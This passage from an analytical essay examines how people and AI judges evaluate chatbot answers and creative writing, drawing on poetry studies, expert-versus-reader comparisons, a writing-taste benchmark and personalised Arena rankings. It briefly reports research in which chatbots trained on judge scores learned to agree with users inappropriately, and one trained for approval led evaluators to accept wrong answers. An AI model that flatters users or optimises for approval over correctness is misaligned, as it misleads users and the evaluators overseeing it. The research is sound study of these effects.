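When users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, however, Arena voters' preference for agreement reversed slightly, to −3.5 points. A user's phrasing can indicate which role the chatbot should take, and some users evidently want a critic.

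None of this isolates the effect of the question raters were asked, because the datasets also differ in their raters, topics and models. A cleaner test would show similar people the same pairs of answers and randomly vary whether they are asked which answer they like more, which would help them more, or which they would want a friend to receive. If the more agreeable answer won only when people were asked which they liked more, evaluators would know that raters can distinguish pleasure from benefit and that a single vote doesn't capture the difference.

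Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with a language model as the judge. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had another model write two sets of grading instructions for each, one favouring the value and one favouring its opposite. They then trained copies of a small chatbot on the judge's scores. The prompt for these instructions did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views, and those for social harmony rewarded avoiding awkward corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

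After 1,000 steps of training, all 20 chatbots whose judge favoured the value inappropriately agreed with the user more often than their counterparts did, at average rates of 39.9% and 36.9%. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 values chosen at random gave mixed results, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is. It does show that "supportive" can come to mean "agrees with the user" when someone writes the grading instructions, before any rater has seen an answer.

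## Readers and experts as judges of writing

The view that approval is the quality itself is strongest for writing, because a preference for one poem over another involves no prediction that later events could refute, whereas a user who prefers bad advice may later discover that it was bad. However, different groups of readers approve of different writing, which is a difficulty for this view.

### Simple poems and famous poets

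In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery published two experiments on poetry. Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* describes the first, in which 1,634 people each read five poems by a well-known poet and five that ChatGPT-3.5 had written in that poet's style. They did slightly worse than chance at telling which were which.

In the second experiment, 696 people rated ten poems for 14 qualities. Five were by Chaucer, Shakespeare, Dickinson, T. S. Eliot and the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote the other five in the styles of five different poets. The researchers told some participants that people had written all the poems, told others that an AI had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) reanalysed the results in *Beauty Is Human*. When asked how good each poem was, the 230 people who had been told nothing gave the AI poems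 an average of 5.30 out of 7 and the human poems 4.18.

According to Nature Asia, Porter and Machery suggest that people liked the AI poems because the poems were more direct and accessible. They also think that readers "misinterpret the complexity of human poems as incoherence generated by AI" (quoted in PsyPost's *People cannot tell AI-generated from human-written poetry*). These explanations differ because a reader who understands Eliot and finds the poem tiresome is reporting a taste, while one who takes it for meaningless machine output has made a mistake.

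Mistakes about authorship can't account for much of the AI poems' lead. Participants rated a poem 0.89 points higher when they believed that a person had written it, but they believed this of 61% of the AI poems and 55% of the human ones. That difference would add only about 0.05 points to the AI poems' average, compared with their lead of 1.12. Readers may still have thought the human poems incoherent without concluding that a machine wrote them. Researchers could test this by giving some readers notes that explain the difficult lines. If the human poems then overtook the AI ones, the original ratings would have reflected confusion more than taste.

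The experiment used only ten poems and a model that was already old in 2024, so it can't show how readers would rate current models' poems. The computer scientist Ernest Davis reached the opposite verdict on the same kind of poem in a reply called *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024).

Later studies have mostly agreed with the original. Marklová, Vinš and colleagues (2025), in *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?*, had GPT-4.5 add a stanza to existing Czech poems and compared it with the stanza the poet had written next. On a five-point scale, 126 Czech speakers liked the AI stanzas more (2.0 against 1.4). For contemporary verse, they also thought the AI stanzas made much more sense (2.49 against 1.61), while for nonsense verse the two were close. This fits the idea that people enjoy what they can easily follow. But the readers saw each stanza without the rest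 of its poem, which may have been unfair to poets whose stanzas depend on earlier lines. In a smaller test, *Creating a digital poet* (2026) found that 50 humanities students and graduates couldn't distinguish a model's poems from those of established poets, though it didn't measure which they liked.

### Trained writers and general readers

Few of the readers in these experiments were experts. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked experts and general readers to judge the same texts. Their experts were 28 writers, nearly all from leading American Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. Each wrote passages of up to 450 words imitating acclaimed authors such as Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro, working from 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a summary of what the passage should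 contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions.

The researchers also fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, training each one further on that author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing who had written them. They judged which was better written and, in a separate task, which was closer in style to the author's original. No writer judged their own passages.

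Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as odds ratios, which here need some care. If the AI passage wins a share p of the judgments, the odds of choosing it are p / (1 − p), and the odds of choosing the human passage are (1 − p) / p. The published figure is the first divided by the second:

odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)]²

The squaring makes preferences look stronger than they were. Human passages won less than three times as often as AI ones when the odds ratio was 0.13, which would normally mean almost eight times as often. The table converts each odds ratio into the AI's win rate.

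| Judges and question | Prompted AI: odds ratio | Win rate | Fine-tuned AI: odds ratio | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

When the models had only instructions and examples, readers and experts disagreed about which passages were better written. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI's passages.

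The trained writers also agreed with one another more than the general readers did about the quality of the fine-tuned passages. Agreement was 0.67 among the writers and 0.12 among the readers, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Two writers would therefore choose the same passage about 84% of the time, and two readers about 63%. The writers mostly agreed on which passage in a pair was better, and slightly more often it was the AI's, so their 58% did not come from a faint preference for AI in every pair.

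The companion paper *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) examined the reasons judges gave. General readers mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, characters' inner lives, imagery and syntax. Both groups were judging real features of the texts, so treating either set of votes as noise would be wrong.

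### What it means to win over the experts

Fine-tuning raised the AI's win rate among the trained writers from 27% to 58%, so experts can be won over too. If popular approval is only a proxy for quality, experts' approval may not be a safer one, depending on how the model raised its win rate.

The model had learned to write passages like those in an author's books from summaries of their contents, and the experts' approval rose as a by-product. Goodhart's law is a poor explanation of this result, because the training neither used the judges' votes nor targeted their approval. When Wen and colleagues did train a chatbot for approval, its evaluators accepted more wrong answers.

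Someone who holds the proxy view can reply that fine-tuning removed the clues experts rely on. An automatic detector identified 97% of the prompted passages as AI-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, the trained writers tended to reject passages that the detector found machine-like, and the density of clichés explained about 16% of that tendency. Afterwards it explained almost none. If the writers had taken clichés as a sign of thoughtless writing, they might have trusted the fine-tuned passages without good reason because the clichés were gone.

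That reply would be more convincing about a novel. In this experiment, the human and AI writers all worked from a summary that supplied the events and characters, so the judges were comparing prose rather than ideas. A 450-word passage with fewer clichés may simply be better prose. The experts' verdict also doesn't show that the AI can match Atwood or Ishiguro, because its competitors were early-career writers imitating them. A model trained on experts' votes about short passages could still neglect whatever makes a whole book work.

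Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had chosen AI passages. Many lost confidence in their own judgment, and some moved towards defining the purpose of writing by its process and intention instead of its aesthetic quality. Unlike the shoppers who lowered their ratings in hindsight, the writers had learned nothing new about the words they had judged. If intention is part of literary quality, the blind votes left it out, including when the experts preferred the human passages.

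### A test in which taste is the construct

Style control holds length and formatting fixed to measure the rest of an answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) does roughly the reverse with WritingPreferenceBench, a test that tries to hold grammar, factual accuracy and length fixed so that only taste remains. Correctness is then the unwanted influence, and the test is meant to measure creativity, style and emotional effect.

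The test has 1,200 pairs of texts in English and 600 in Chinese, covering fiction, poetry, advertising and other genres. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and the researchers discarded those with serious errors. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative enough to publish and 2 meant competent but predictable. A pair entered the test only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text and the scores differed by at least one point.

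Ying and colleagues then checked how often AI judges picked the text that the annotators preferred. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Type of judge | Number tested | Average accuracy | Best score in either language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that output only a score | 4 | 52.7% | 62.6% |
| Reward models that write out reasoning first | 3 | 64.6% | 81.8% |
| General language models | 14 | 53.9% | 68.7% |

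The paper's summary gives 81.8% as the accuracy of reward models that reason first, but that is one model's score in English. The same model scored 73.3% in Chinese, and the average for reward models that reason first is much lower. Reasoning didn't reliably help the general language models, 2025 systems such as Claude 4 Opus and OpenAI's o3.

These results show that a reward model can be good at spotting errors but almost useless at predicting which of two correct stories people will prefer. Training a chatbot to score well with such a model would do little to improve its fiction. The results also suggest that taste isn't arbitrary, at least among these annotators, because one model predicted their choices fairly well.

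Some of the details are less reliable. Two of the score-only models have identical English results in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The Chinese poetry scores are mostly multiples of one eleventh, which suggests there were only 11 pairs, so the extreme swings between genres may be partly luck. The matching for length also seems loose, because the lengths of the preferred English texts varied three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

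A larger limitation is that the test measures the taste of its annotators, who practised together, discussed their disagreements and followed a scoring guide that ranks originality above predictability. The researchers then removed pairs on which the annotators still disagreed. An AI judge that preferred easy-to-follow prose, as the general readers did, might do badly on the test even though many people would agree with it.

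### How far individual users differ

Even the division into experts and general readers may be too coarse. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had voted at least 25 times. The correlation between these personal rankings and the overall ranking averaged 0.43 with Elo, a scoring method from chess, and only 0.04 with the Bradley-Terry model. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall leaderboard is misleading for most users.

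The two methods used the same votes, so the gap between 0.43 and 0.04 can't come from a difference in people's preferences. Bradley-Terry scores are unstable when votes are scarce. If a model has won all three of its contests with one user, the formula makes its score as high as the software allows. Elo starts every model at the same score and adjusts it a little after each vote, which limits how far a few votes can move it.

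Even 0.43 probably exaggerates the disagreement. These users had made an average of 59 requests each, which gives each of 20 models about six contests. Six contests measure a model's win rate with a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Suppose the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. A user who shared the crowd's taste exactly would then be expected to produce a correlation of only

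√(15² / (15² + 20²)) = 0.6

Gârbacea and colleagues have some evidence that the differences between users are real. They predicted users' Elo rankings of models from the topics and style of their requests, with 35% less error than predicting the average ranking for everyone. But they tested this on only 18 users, and chose the design of their prediction model by its performance on the same 18. Users who ask about different topics also don't necessarily have different tastes. A programmer and a novelist may rank models differently because the models differ in skill at code and fiction, even if both people would agree about any particular answer.

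In *The Reader is the Metric* (2025), Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno looked for differences in taste more directly, using 101 readers' judgments of stories from five earlier studies. They modelled each reader's preferences separately, then sorted the readers into two groups by preference, without using information about their expertise. One group, mostly general readers, gave more weight to features of sentences and vocabulary. The other, mostly critics and professional writers, gave more weight to themes, rhythm and changes of emotion.

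The share of comparisons in which readers preferred AI writing ranged from 58% among business students to 2% among literary experts. This gap may partly reflect the texts they judged, because the students compared a small model's writing with that of average writers, while the experts compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*. The trained writers and general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' study judged the same pairs, so their disagreement is better evidence that taste varies with training.

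### Averaging the audiences

An evaluator could simply combine everyone's votes. That evens out individual mistakes, but it works less well if the groups want different things.

In the comparison of prompted models, trained writers chose the AI passage for quality 27% of the time and general readers 57%. Each pair had three judgments from trained writers and 19 from general readers. The AI wins about 53% of the time if all votes count equally, but about 42% if the two groups get equal weight. The winner therefore depends on how many people of each kind the researchers recruited, which is unrelated to the quality of the writing.

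After fine-tuning, any weighting of readers and experts would put the AI ahead, so averaging their judgments does not change the order. The average can still hide which raters prefer the AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that the fine-tuned AI was ahead on quality for 28 of 30 authors, but they pooled about 21 general readers with three trained writers on each pair. They also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI-written passages. That figure, too, could hide sharp divisions among readers.

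### Deferring to experts

Trained writers could judge the writing instead of ordinary readers. They notice more, give more detailed reasons and agree with one another, so they resemble Hume's true judges.

Critics may call this elitist, and the make-up of the expert group gives them some support. The writers were between 25 and 35, lived in the United States and had mostly studied in similar programmes. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the literary critic Mark McGurl's observation that the principles such programmes teach reflect changing beliefs about identity, labour, gender and class. Judges who learned the same principles will tend to agree with each other, but their agreement doesn't give general readers, such as a parent choosing a bedtime story, a reason to adopt those principles.

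Defenders of expertise can answer the charge of elitism by arguing that experts predict which writing people will continue to value. A cliché that pleases general readers may bore experts, who have seen it far more often. If general readers would also tire of it after reading more, the experts are predicting those readers' later opinion, so their judgment is not elitist.

This is a good argument, but none of these studies followed readers for long enough to test it. Researchers could give general readers a few AI stories every week for a year and see whether their choices move towards the experts'. Evidence about which books last for generations would be harder to interpret, because experts' approval can cause a book to last as well as predict that it will. Teachers choose what pupils read, and editors choose what to reprint.

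The poetry experiment comes closest to comparing first impressions with lasting regard. Readers have admired Shakespeare and Chaucer for centuries, yet the participants preferred ChatGPT-3.5's poems. Judgments on a first reading can therefore differ greatly from a long-standing reputation. The participants may still have judged well for themselves, since Chaucer wrote for people who could easily read medieval English.

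People who defer to experts also have to do so when they dislike the result. Someone who cited the experts' judgment against prompted AI must accept the experts' preference for the fine-tuned version, or explain what they missed.

### Reporting each audience separately

Evaluators can publish a result for each group instead of choosing between them. Gârbacea and colleagues propose separate rankings for different types of user, and *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), a study of very short Spanish fiction, recommends collecting both expert criticism and general readers' reactions. Separate results show that prompted AI pleased one audience but not the other, which the average of 53% does not show.

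Smaller groups give less certain results. If an evaluator splits 10,000 votes on two models equally between two audiences, the margin of error for each is about 1.4 percentage points. With 100 audiences, the margin is about 10 points, and many apparent differences in taste will be due to chance. The members of each group must also have similar tastes. General readers agreed so little about quality that a single figure for them still averages people who like different things. Before adding another audience, an evaluator should check that its members agree with each other more than with outsiders, and that the difference appears again in new votes.

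Even with separate results for each group, a developer has to decide which audience to please, and can often do so from the purpose of the writing. The editor of a literary magazine can use the trained writers' results, and a company that makes bedtime stories can ask parents and children. A general chatbot writes for all of them, so its developer would need a way to tell from each request who will read the writing.
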